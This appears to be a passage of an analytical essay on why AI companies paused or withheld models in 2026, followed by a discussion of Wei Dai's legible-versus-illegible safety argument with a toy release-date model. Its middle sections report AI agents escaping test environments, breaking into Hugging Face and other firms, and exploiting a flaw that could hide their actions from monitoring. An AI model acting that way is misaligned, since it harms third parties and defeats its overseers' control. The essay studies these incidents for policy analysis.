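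## 2026: models held back over hacking ability and unauthorised actions

In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release a model because it was too good at hacking. In September OpenAI shelved a model over concerns about unauthorised behaviour, and by the end of November Anthropic had paused the general release of its most capable new models. These cases are the best evidence against the strong version of the sceptics' claim, that danger never decides a release. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, both companies had paying customers and a lot of revenue to lose.

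The companies said they were worried about harm. They may also have wanted to avoid regulatory action, lawsuits or more bad press after a public incident, save scarce computing capacity, or advertise the power of their technology and their own sense of responsibility. These motives can coexist, but they would lead to different behaviour. For example, a company short of computing capacity would resume once it had more chips, while one worried about a flaw would resume once it had fixed it.

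### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework used to require the company to halt the training of any model that crossed a set threshold, unless it was sure the model was safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses. Semafor quotes a board member who wrote that the company preferred this to tying itself "to the mast".

The Next Web reports that the new version commits Anthropic only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In this case, competitive pressure outweighed both the old promise and the disappointment of people who had trusted it.

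Days later the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It accepted a costly fight over how customers could use its models at about the same time as it gave up its promise to stop training.

Anthropic's decisions after the February change are more informative because the company had much more freedom to launch. Under the old rule, holding back a model might have shown only that the company kept its word.

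### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too powerful for public release. In internal tests, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld every model of this class from the public, partly because, the company said, Mythos was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) later listed this practice among both Anthropic's and OpenAI's precautions.

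Restricting access makes sense for this kind of danger. A security flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody fixes it, so a model that finds flaws does the most good if defenders get it first.

Few ordinary customers would have missed this ability, so Mythos is close to the kind of case that could refute the strong claim. Anthropic acted on its own tests, before any publicised incident involving the model. If criminals had used Mythos to rob a bank, Anthropic would have had terrible press, but only because of the harm the criminals did.

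Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may also have made it more cautious, since it had good reason not to give officials something else to complain about. But a company anxious to please the government could also have kept quiet about what Mythos could do.

Limited computing capacity is a weaker explanation. A large new model is expensive to run, and limiting access saves money. But in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, while refusing to release Mythos 5, the version without them. The two presumably cost about the same to run, so limited capacity can't explain why the public got only one of them.

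The advertising explanation is harder to dismiss. Calling one's own product "too powerful to release" is flattering, and some commentators compared the announcement with OpenAI's about GPT-2. Amodei has continued to describe the model in dramatic terms, writing in an essay on his website that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and revealed real risks to banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Anthropic gained attention from the hold and could still earn money from its partners. But it kept its best model from most of its customers for two months, when it could have boasted about the model's abilities while selling it to them.

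### The US government restricts Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and said it was more capable than any model the company had previously made generally available. Some of the product's precautions themselves caused embarrassment, because Anthropic had been quietly downgrading certain user requests. The company changed course within two days, after users and commentators complained.

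The US government then restricted Fable 5 over national security concerns, and Anthropic took the model offline for about 18 days. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, explains the reasoning. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too great a hacking risk to release, so Fable 5's safety depended on the added safeguards. Users who could easily get around them would have something close to Mythos 5.

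The week before Anthropic launched Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The order divided responsibility for testing among several national security bodies, including the National Security Agency. Officials can't have had 30 days with Fable 5 under the order, although Anthropic may have shared it earlier.

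Anthropic's own priorities are clearer from the launch than from this forced withdrawal. Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough to sell the model, and the government disagreed, or at least wasn't yet convinced. Embarrassment, computing capacity and advertising don't explain the 18-day withdrawal, because Anthropic didn't choose it.

### Agents break into Hugging Face

Until July, outsiders knew about these models' hacking ability mostly from the developers' descriptions. Then Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, detected an intrusion into its systems. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. The intruders were *agents*, models that use software to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they had escaped from OpenAI's closed test environment.

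KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents that other developers soon disclosed. On 30 July Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. On 5 August Meta said its Muse model had broken into another company, and blamed a misconfiguration during testing by an outside firm. On 18 September Google said Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

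The models took unauthorised actions while trying to complete a task that testers had given them, not at a criminal's request. A developer can reduce deliberate misuse by choosing its customers carefully, but that does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company before it has any customers.

What prompted each disclosure matters for the timing test. Google told the public about the break-ins four months later, and only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Anthropic disclosed its incidents after its own review, but it did so nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when every developer could expect to be asked about similar incidents.

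### Training pauses in August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on models it intended to release. In this part of training, a developer rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI said that as models improve, the risks of "developing and testing them internally also grow", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

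These pauses in training delay later models, though they did not hold back a finished product. They also address a danger that remains when a model is kept private. If OpenAI had worried only about embarrassment in earlier years, it could have relaxed once the public couldn't use a model. That changed with the Hugging Face break-in, because a model the public couldn't use had caused the biggest scandal of the year.

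The pause came four weeks after OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links it directly to the escape. Because the pause followed publicity, embarrassment would explain it about as well as danger would. OpenAI was also thinking about regulators, since Altman said in July that he had spoken to White House officials about the need to pace AI development.

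OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff, because a company can lose people it needs if they think it is reckless, regardless of press coverage. In late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition asking for a way to slow AI development. Axios reports that the head of ethics, the head of safety systems and other senior people concerned with safety had recently left OpenAI.

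On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pauses. Gizmodo reports that the company had stopped outside testers' hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and had briefly stopped its internal ones until it put preliminary protections in place. According to Axios, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

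The exit criteria are good evidence that Anthropic wanted the problem fixed. If the company had only been waiting for attention to fade, it would not have needed them, and it gave up product work in the meantime. Stopping the outside evaluations is more ambiguous, because it prevented further break-ins during tests but also meant outsiders learned less about what the next models could do.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised its flattering ChatGPT update, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were "a good first step". But he said the public needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Axios observed that neither company was stopping.

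### GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse

While OpenAI was tightening its research environments, it was also preparing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, which it had never given to a model before, and two days later it began releasing Astra.

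OpenAI gave the general public a version of the model that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave a small group of testers its full abilities, as Axios explained in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The model's rating thus led OpenAI to restrict the release rather than stop it, much as the "High" rating for biology had in 2025.

OpenAI held back the ability that could hurt other people and sold the rest, so the restriction closely matches the danger. It also came before any publicised misuse of Astra. But OpenAI had been in the news over hacking for six weeks and could easily foresee the press coverage if a customer used Astra to attack a hospital. Officials had also shown in June that they would intervene if they distrusted a developer's safeguards.

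OpenAI was short of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. The shortage explains the closed sign-ups but not the refusals, because a company that wanted to save capacity would limit how much people used the model, whatever they asked about.

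In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had also postponed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said this while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and a voluntary delay is a useful example for that argument. Muse's break-in had been public since early August. Muse is the weakest of the year's cases because Zuckerberg's statement doesn't establish when Meta decided on the delay or what its tests had found. Danger, embarrassment and a wish to head off regulation are all possible reasons.

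### OpenAI's September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Public alarm grew in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". His comments drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its development, perhaps with rivals, but warned that some rivals might refuse.

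A few days later, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. His company, Anthropic, and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale, but he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

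On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments, and that they found routes to the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed on 1 October.

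OpenAI ended this pause after making specific repairs, as a company worried about danger should. Going by the dates, it also apparently began the pause several days before the press reported it. However, the Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents of agents probing US government websites, so OpenAI may have been responding to more than one problem. Eleven days was too short to add much computing capacity.

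The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

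During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI said it would delay releasing a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Thomas Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

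Customers want agents largely for their persistence, since a program that gives up at the first obstacle isn't very useful. But an agent that never gives up may eventually bypass restrictions meant to stop it. OpenAI therefore had to hold back a model whose main commercial improvement was closely connected with its main danger.

This was strictly a hold, since OpenAI acted on its researchers' findings before the public had any access. It wasn't obvious advertising either, since "didn't quite meet the bar" is a much more modest description of a model than "too powerful to release". A persistent agent also uses more computing capacity because it works longer on each task, so a company short of chips might have found the delay easier to accept, but Jain didn't give that as a reason.

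The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing responsible. But The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. It is much harder to separate fear of embarrassment from concern about danger. The press had been writing about unauthorised behaviour by OpenAI's agents for two months, and a public model that did the same thing would have badly hurt both the company's reputation and whoever it attacked. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on the successor, so it gave up less than Anthropic had when it kept Mythos from the public.

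### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced another delay. News reports differed on what the company had delayed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) described a pause in both training and release, and Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's public release.

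The passage Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay shows that Anthropic took separate measures. It "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and delayed some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. It had found them inadequate for more capable models. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

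The six-week delay applied to the pretraining of a later model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company also paused releases, but it did not postpone a finished model by exactly six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* correctly distinguished the two measures.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, confirmed on 3 December that the models already on sale stayed available. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had updated its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, so the release pause was new. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei did not name the models he had pushed back or give the length of the delay, so nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how much revenue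 it gave up.

### Why Anthropic delayed

Anthropic delayed training to allow time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve *alignment*, the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. The company was moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to this work, having already moved dozens. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Business Today. Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

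The release pause is better evidence of concern about danger than the training delay, because it rests on a specific finding. It concerned misuse classifiers, which guard against people who ask for dangerous help, whereas the summer's scandals were mostly about models that acted without permission. Anthropic was therefore holding models back over a weakness that had received less attention. It had recently become better at finding such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company completed an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons classifiers, which it aimed to make at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find gaps. Anthropic hasn't said that this system led to the pause, but the order of events would fit.

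Anthropic was nevertheless under heavy criticism. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. The weekend before the essay, people in the industry also shared rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought them overblown. Amodei said that no incident caused the delay, but that doesn't rule out that the delay was a response to this criticism.

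He also had a political reason. Johnson describes the midterm elections earlier in November as partly a voter backlash against AI, and the new Democratic majority in the House of Representatives had promised to regulate it. Most of Amodei's essay proposes legislation. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards. Both companies evidently wanted to influence the coming rules.

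Amodei proposes that the law should block companies from training or releasing models above certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had removed a similar rule from its own policy in February. His proposal is consistent with Kaplan's explanation for the removal, that Anthropic didn't want to be bound while its competitors were free. Amodei also wants developers to remain liable for negligence. A costly delay would help a company defend itself against such a claim, so the delay has some legal value to Anthropic too.

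A chip shortage could explain the postponement, but little evidence supports this. Postponing a large training run frees computing capacity that Anthropic could use to serve customers. But freeing capacity doesn't require the company to move more than 100 of its model builders to safety work, and smaller research projects were due to continue.

### A delay that investors liked

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement and closed up 15.9%. Scripps News puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the day's gain was roughly $180 billion if that estimate came after the rise, or $210 billion if it came before. If investors reward restraint this much, a delay costs the owners nothing, so it is poor evidence of sacrifice.

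The delay may not have caused the rise. Investors who believed the encryption rumours had reason to think Anthropic's technology was extraordinarily powerful. The shares were also volatile, having fallen from a first-day value of $2 trillion in less than two weeks. And Amodei couldn't have known beforehand that investors would welcome the news. He had good reason to expect the opposite, since Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

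Amodei (2026) openly treats a good reputation for safety as useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested" in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Advertising responsible practices is therefore part of his stated plan for making the whole industry safer, and it works only if the practices are real enough to impress people who know the field.

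Zvi is only partly persuaded. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he says, circumstances dictate its choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, including METR, who might be able to check its reasons for a delay. But Zvi says the big developers haven't given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

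Some of the measures were modest. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, during which it will still use each new model for safety research.

### Which decisions came before publicity

| Decision in 2026 | Had similar incidents already made news? | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from the public, April | No | Its own tests |
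| Anthropic takes Fable 5 offline, June | No | US government restrictions |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Yes | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic pauses evaluations and product work, August | Yes | Break-ins that its own review found |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, September | Yes | Its own "Critical" rating |
| Meta delays Muse, by mid-September | Probably | Unspecified safety and security concerns |
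| OpenAI pauses frontier training, September | Yes | An escape during research |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Yes | Its researchers' concerns |
| Anthropic pauses new releases, by November | Partly | Weak misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Yes | Security and alignment work, with no incident given |

Only the decision to hold back Mythos Preview was clearly made by the company itself and before any similar scandal. It is the best counterexample to the strong claim, but how convincing it is depends on how much weight one gives to the publicity Anthropic gained.

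Most of the later decisions came after the Hugging Face break-in but before the model in question had embarrassed anyone. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it, so the company was at least trying to prevent the next incident. If it had cared only about scandals that had already happened, it would have released the model and waited for complaints, as it did with the flattering ChatGPT update.

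### When dangerous behaviour is itself embarrassing

Before July 2026, a company could usually expect a hidden hacking ability to attract little notice. Since then, an agent that breaks into someone else's computers has been front-page news as well as a sign that its developer can't control it. Such a failure is both embarrassing and dangerous, so companies now often hold models back for both reasons at once.

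This changes the company's calculation even if its managers care only about money. The company in the invented example would ignore a disaster less likely than 0.5% unless the model also risked a scandal. When one flaw brings both risks, a company that acts to avoid bad press also protects the public. Amodei's account of recruitment gives developers another reason for caution, because skilled people can refuse to work for a developer they consider reckless.

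It also makes motives harder to identify. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would have looked much the same from outside whether the company wanted only to avoid headlines or only to avoid harm, so both the sceptics and the companies can claim such a case as support. Mythos Preview is more informative because the public did not yet worry about what it could do.

The overlap covers only dangers that people can see. The victim of a break-in may notice it and complain. But a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon has no victims until somebody tries, and a thief who copies a model's weights has good reason to keep quiet. For these dangers, a company still has to act on its own tests, as Anthropic did with Mythos and says it is doing with its misuse classifiers.

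Fear of embarrassment can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching 141,000 test runs, which led to bad headlines that a less thorough company would have avoided. Google disclosed its own only when a newspaper asked.

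## What the claim implies for work on recognised safety problems

Wei Dai argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published on 4 November 2025, that some research meant to make AI safer may make the world more dangerous. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, and has written about AI safety for many years. He assumes that company leaders hold back a model when they recognise a safety problem in it. If they do so only when the problem is embarrassing, as sceptics say, his warning applies to research on embarrassing problems, which is not the kind he had in mind.

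### Dai's argument

Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to follow or in a blind spot that many people share. Real problems fall on a spectrum between these extremes. He reasons as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or let someone else release it, while a legible problem still looks unsolved.
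2. Solving legible problems therefore brings forward the release of extremely capable AI.
3. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, which leaders will probably overlook when they decide.
4. For anyone who mainly wants to prevent human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, work on highly legible problems therefore has little value and may do harm.

Many people who worry about extinction refuse to help make AI more capable, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Dai thinks solving legible safety problems has the same drawback. He would rather researchers made illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, and he arrived at the argument after wondering why it bothered him that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic.

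Dai at first gave no examples of illegible problems, because he expected most readers to misunderstand them or dismiss them as unreal. Five days later he listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that power gained through AI may corrupt the people who hold it. Another is that AI systems may not be good enough at philosophy to avoid catastrophic errors. Neither seems likely to cause a scandal at a product launch.

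### Dai's examples of problems that stop releases

Dai was more willing to name legible problems. Two of his examples are mainly embarrassing, namely "wokeness" at xAI and a stated wish for human extinction at most other companies. Another, helping terrorists on demand, is also dangerous.

Dai's last two examples cover only conspicuous failures, because he wrote of an "explicit desire" for extinction and of help "on demand". The less conspicuous versions of both problems are more dangerous. A company that tested only for the conspicuous ones would miss a model that wanted to harm people but never said so, and might miss one that helped a terrorist who posed as a graduate student.

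Companies have also released models without fully solving the problem of models helping people develop weapons. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to models that might help with biological weapons, and released those models with no reported delay. Dai's first premise allows for this, because he counts a problem as open only while leaders, given what they know, think it is unsolved. Leaders who think the safeguards are good enough, rightly or wrongly, therefore have no reason to wait.

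### Doubts about the halt assumption

One commenter on Dai's essay doubted the first premise, which they called "the halt assumption". The commenter wrote that alignment was plainly still unsolved, yet nobody in charge was moving to stop, and that the Pentagon had announced its contract with xAI about a week after Grok praised Hitler. Another reader expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

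Other commenters doubted it for different reasons. One thought people with the right incentives could be "amazing at not noticing" even an obvious problem. Another argued that a reasonable developer might knowingly release an AI with unsolved problems because it considered holding back even riskier. Better explanations from researchers might help leaders who fail to notice a problem, but would do little to sway those who have already weighed the danger and decided to go ahead.

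The commenter who named the halt assumption also worried that if Dai was wrong, researchers who took his advice would leave urgent work for "navel-gazing". That would be the case if the best-understood problems were also the most important and companies were going to release their models anyway. Researchers are scarce, and the essay had some effect of this kind on one reader, who reported caring slightly less about protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

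The objection closest to the sceptics' claim came from a reader who thought companies such as OpenAI and xAI released updates regardless of most alignment concerns, "except perhaps the superficial ones that are bad for PR". Someone replied that the models released so far weren't very dangerous, so the lack of holds on releases was less alarming than it looked. This reply was fair for most of the years before 2025, but it was weaker by the time of the thread, because two developers had said they couldn't rule out that their new models would help someone make a biological weapon.

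A more specific objection concerned Carlsmith's expected work on Anthropic's *model specification*, a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because its specification was poor, so if Carlsmith stayed away, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with worse instructions, which could make it more likely to seize power. The commenter seems right about the release date, except where a clearer specification prevents a scandal that would have delayed the model.

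The same commenter objected to Dai's assumption that other things are equal. Researchers make faster progress once they can reproduce a problem in the laboratory, for example by deliberately training a model to have it. But once they can reproduce a problem, they can also show it to executives. The best time to work on a problem may therefore be just after it becomes legible, which is when, on Dai's account, the work starts to do harm.

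### Dai's reply

When a reader doubted that legible problems stop releases, Dai told the reader to replace "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", and said the conclusion would still follow.

The revised argument is much harder to dispute. If an unsolved problem is all that keeps a company from releasing a model, solving it brings the release forward. But we can no longer use the argument to identify which research to avoid unless we know which problems stop releases, and executives' understanding of a problem isn't enough to show that it does.

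A comment under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* says alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems, since a company has to recognise a problem before it hires someone to solve it. But a company can fund that work for years without ever delaying a product over the problem. OpenAI measured deception in its models before 2025, but mostly to track progress.

### A model of release dates

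An example with invented months shows how much depends on which problems are gates. Suppose a model is capable enough to sell at month 6. At the current pace, researchers will solve an embarrassing problem at month 12, a dangerous one at month 18 and an illegible one at month 30. The company releases the model once it is capable enough and every problem that counts as a gate has been solved. If *C* is the month when the model is capable enough and *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on are the months when researchers solve the gates, the release date is

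*R* = max(*C*, *G*₁, *G*₂, …).

If only the embarrassing problem blocks release, the company releases the model at month 12. The public then spends 6 months with the dangerous problem unsolved and 18 months with the illegible one unsolved. If the dangerous problem also blocks release, the company releases the model at month 18. Now suppose extra research solves one of the problems four months sooner.

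| Problems that act as gates | Problem solved four months sooner | Release | Months of public exposure to the dangerous problem | Months of public exposure to the illegible problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing only | None | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Embarrassing only | Embarrassing | 8 | 10 | 22 |
| Embarrassing only | Dangerous | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| Embarrassing only | Illegible | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| Embarrassing and dangerous | None | 18 | 0 | 12 |
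| Embarrassing and dangerous | Embarrassing | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Embarrassing and dangerous | Dangerous | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| Embarrassing and dangerous | Illegible | 18 | 0 | 8 |

If sceptics are right about what decides release, Dai's warning applies to brand safety. Making the chatbot polite four months sooner brings its release forward by four months, which exposes the public to both of the other problems for that much longer. Research on the dangerous problem doesn't do this harm, because it leaves the release date unchanged and shortens the public's exposure to that problem. The reader who began to care less about weapons threats would then have drawn the wrong lesson from the warning.

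If companies do delay release until the dangerous problem is solved, Dai's original warning is right. Solving that problem four months sooner means releasing the model four months sooner, which adds four months of exposure to the illegible problem. Several of the holds in 2026 suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI now delay releases until some dangerous problems are solved. The more consistently companies do this, the more his warning applies to research on those problems.

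A researcher who doesn't know which case applies can still compare the stakes. Let *g* be the chance that the dangerous problem is the last gate. Let *d* be the expected harm from a month of public exposure to the dangerous problem and *i* the expected harm from a month of exposure to the illegible one. Each month saved on the dangerous problem prevents harm *d* if the problem isn't a gate, and adds harm *i* if it is. The work does more good than harm when (1 − *g*)*d* > *gi*, or

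*g* < *d* / (*d* + *i*).

If the two problems are equally harmful, the work is worthwhile as long as the chance that companies wait for the dangerous problem to be solved is below one half. If a month of the illegible problem is three times as bad, the chance has to be below one quarter. Dai's conclusion therefore requires either a fairly high chance that companies wait or a belief that the illegible problems are much worse, which he seems to hold.

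### Companies that won't wait indefinitely

In the model, a company never releases an AI system before solving a problem it treats as a gate, but real companies lose patience. Google stopped waiting for LaMDA to become accurate when ChatGPT threatened its business. Suppose the company in the example treats the dangerous problem as a gate but will wait only until month 15, when it expects a rival to launch. Without extra research, it releases its system at month 15, three months before researchers solve the dangerous problem. If extra research saves four months, they solve the problem at month 14 and the company releases the system then. The research removes three months of exposure to the dangerous problem and adds one month of exposure to the illegible one.

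Extra research on dangerous problems therefore does the most good when a company cares about danger but is about to give in to competition. The commenter who expected leaders to accept a 20% chance of catastrophe was describing a more extreme version of this company. The comment was about what leaders would do, but it also gives a reason to work on dangerous problems.

Another commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* pointed out that a catastrophe could also start before release, while a company was testing or even training a model. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. If staff start using a model at month 6, and the dangerous problem is solved 12 months later, the company is exposed to it for those 12 months. Extra research cuts this to 8 months, whenever the model is released. The more of the danger comes from internal use, the less Dai's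 argument counts against solving dangerous problems quickly.

### How much a few months matter

Dai himself doubts that a few extra months would be enough. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he wrote that at least one AI risk other than AI takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. He gave the welfare of AI systems as an example, because solving that problem may depend on understanding consciousness.

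If the illegible problem in the example takes 30 years instead of 30 months, moving the release from month 18 to month 14 lengthens the public's exposure by about 1%, from 342 months to 346. Dai's list of illegible problems includes the possibility that short pauses are worth surprisingly little compared with long ones, because so many separate things could go wrong. If humanity has to solve five independent problems to be safe, and extra time early in a pause raises the chance of solving each from 20% to 30%, the chance of solving all five rises from 0.03% to only 0.24%. Near the end of a long pause, extra time is worth much more, because raising each chance from 80% to 90% raises the chance of solving all five from 33% to 59%.

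By this reasoning, solving a legible problem a few months sooner also does little harm. Dai has a good answer, though, because he may fear losing the long pause itself. He criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, for relying too heavily on the risk that a misaligned AI takes control. If somebody made a breakthrough on that problem, politicians and the public would see no reason left to hold AI back, even though most of the illegible problems would still be unsolved.

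So the strength of his warning depends on whether a long pause is realistic and whether fear of one legible problem is what would sustain it. If governments would never agree to such a pause, solving the problem a little sooner shortens the delay by only a few months, but if they might agree, a breakthrough could shorten it by decades.

### RLHF as a test case

The release-date model treats each problem separately, but one technique can affect several. RLHF, which trains a model on human ratings, taught chatbots to avoid slurs and to refuse many requests for help with weapons. It also made them more useful, so companies had something worth selling sooner.

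In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 against claims that it had done more harm than good. He wrote that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers written by people worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many obvious faults.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had accelerated AI about as much as an extra $10 billion spent on making models more capable, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

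The commenter understates the difference between the two models. ChatGPT used a newer model than the original GPT-3, and anyone could try it free in a simple chat window. The $10 billion figure is a guess about something nobody has measured. Still, if ChatGPT had been as abusive as Tay, OpenAI would have found it very hard to keep it online, and Google probably wouldn't have rushed to release Bard.

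The dispute is about how long companies would have taken to release their models without RLHF. In the example, RLHF brought the release forward by only one month if imitation would have solved the embarrassing problem at month 13, but by eight months if nothing else would have worked until month 20. Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after two days, but that failure can't show whether RLHF was essential or imitation would have been enough, because Meta had used neither RLHF nor training to imitate good answers.

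Christiano replied that other people would almost certainly have developed RLHF. He pointed out that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman was already an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3. He expected Schulman would have done the same thing or something equally good.

If other people would soon have done the same work, though, Christiano's contribution to safety was also smaller than it looks. He can still say that starting early was useful, because it gave researchers more time for the harder work that builds on RLHF. But the objection he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up work hadn't succeeded very well with GPT-3.

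Dai discusses this defence in a footnote, where he takes Christiano's point to be that some legible problems have to be solved before less legible ones. Researchers may need to learn to align today's models before they can attempt *scalable alignment*, which means keeping AI aligned as it becomes more capable than the people supervising it. In the release-date example, if a technique brings the release forward by four months but also solves the illegible problem six months sooner, the public is exposed to that problem for two months less. Dai questions whether the early work helps that much, and asks whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

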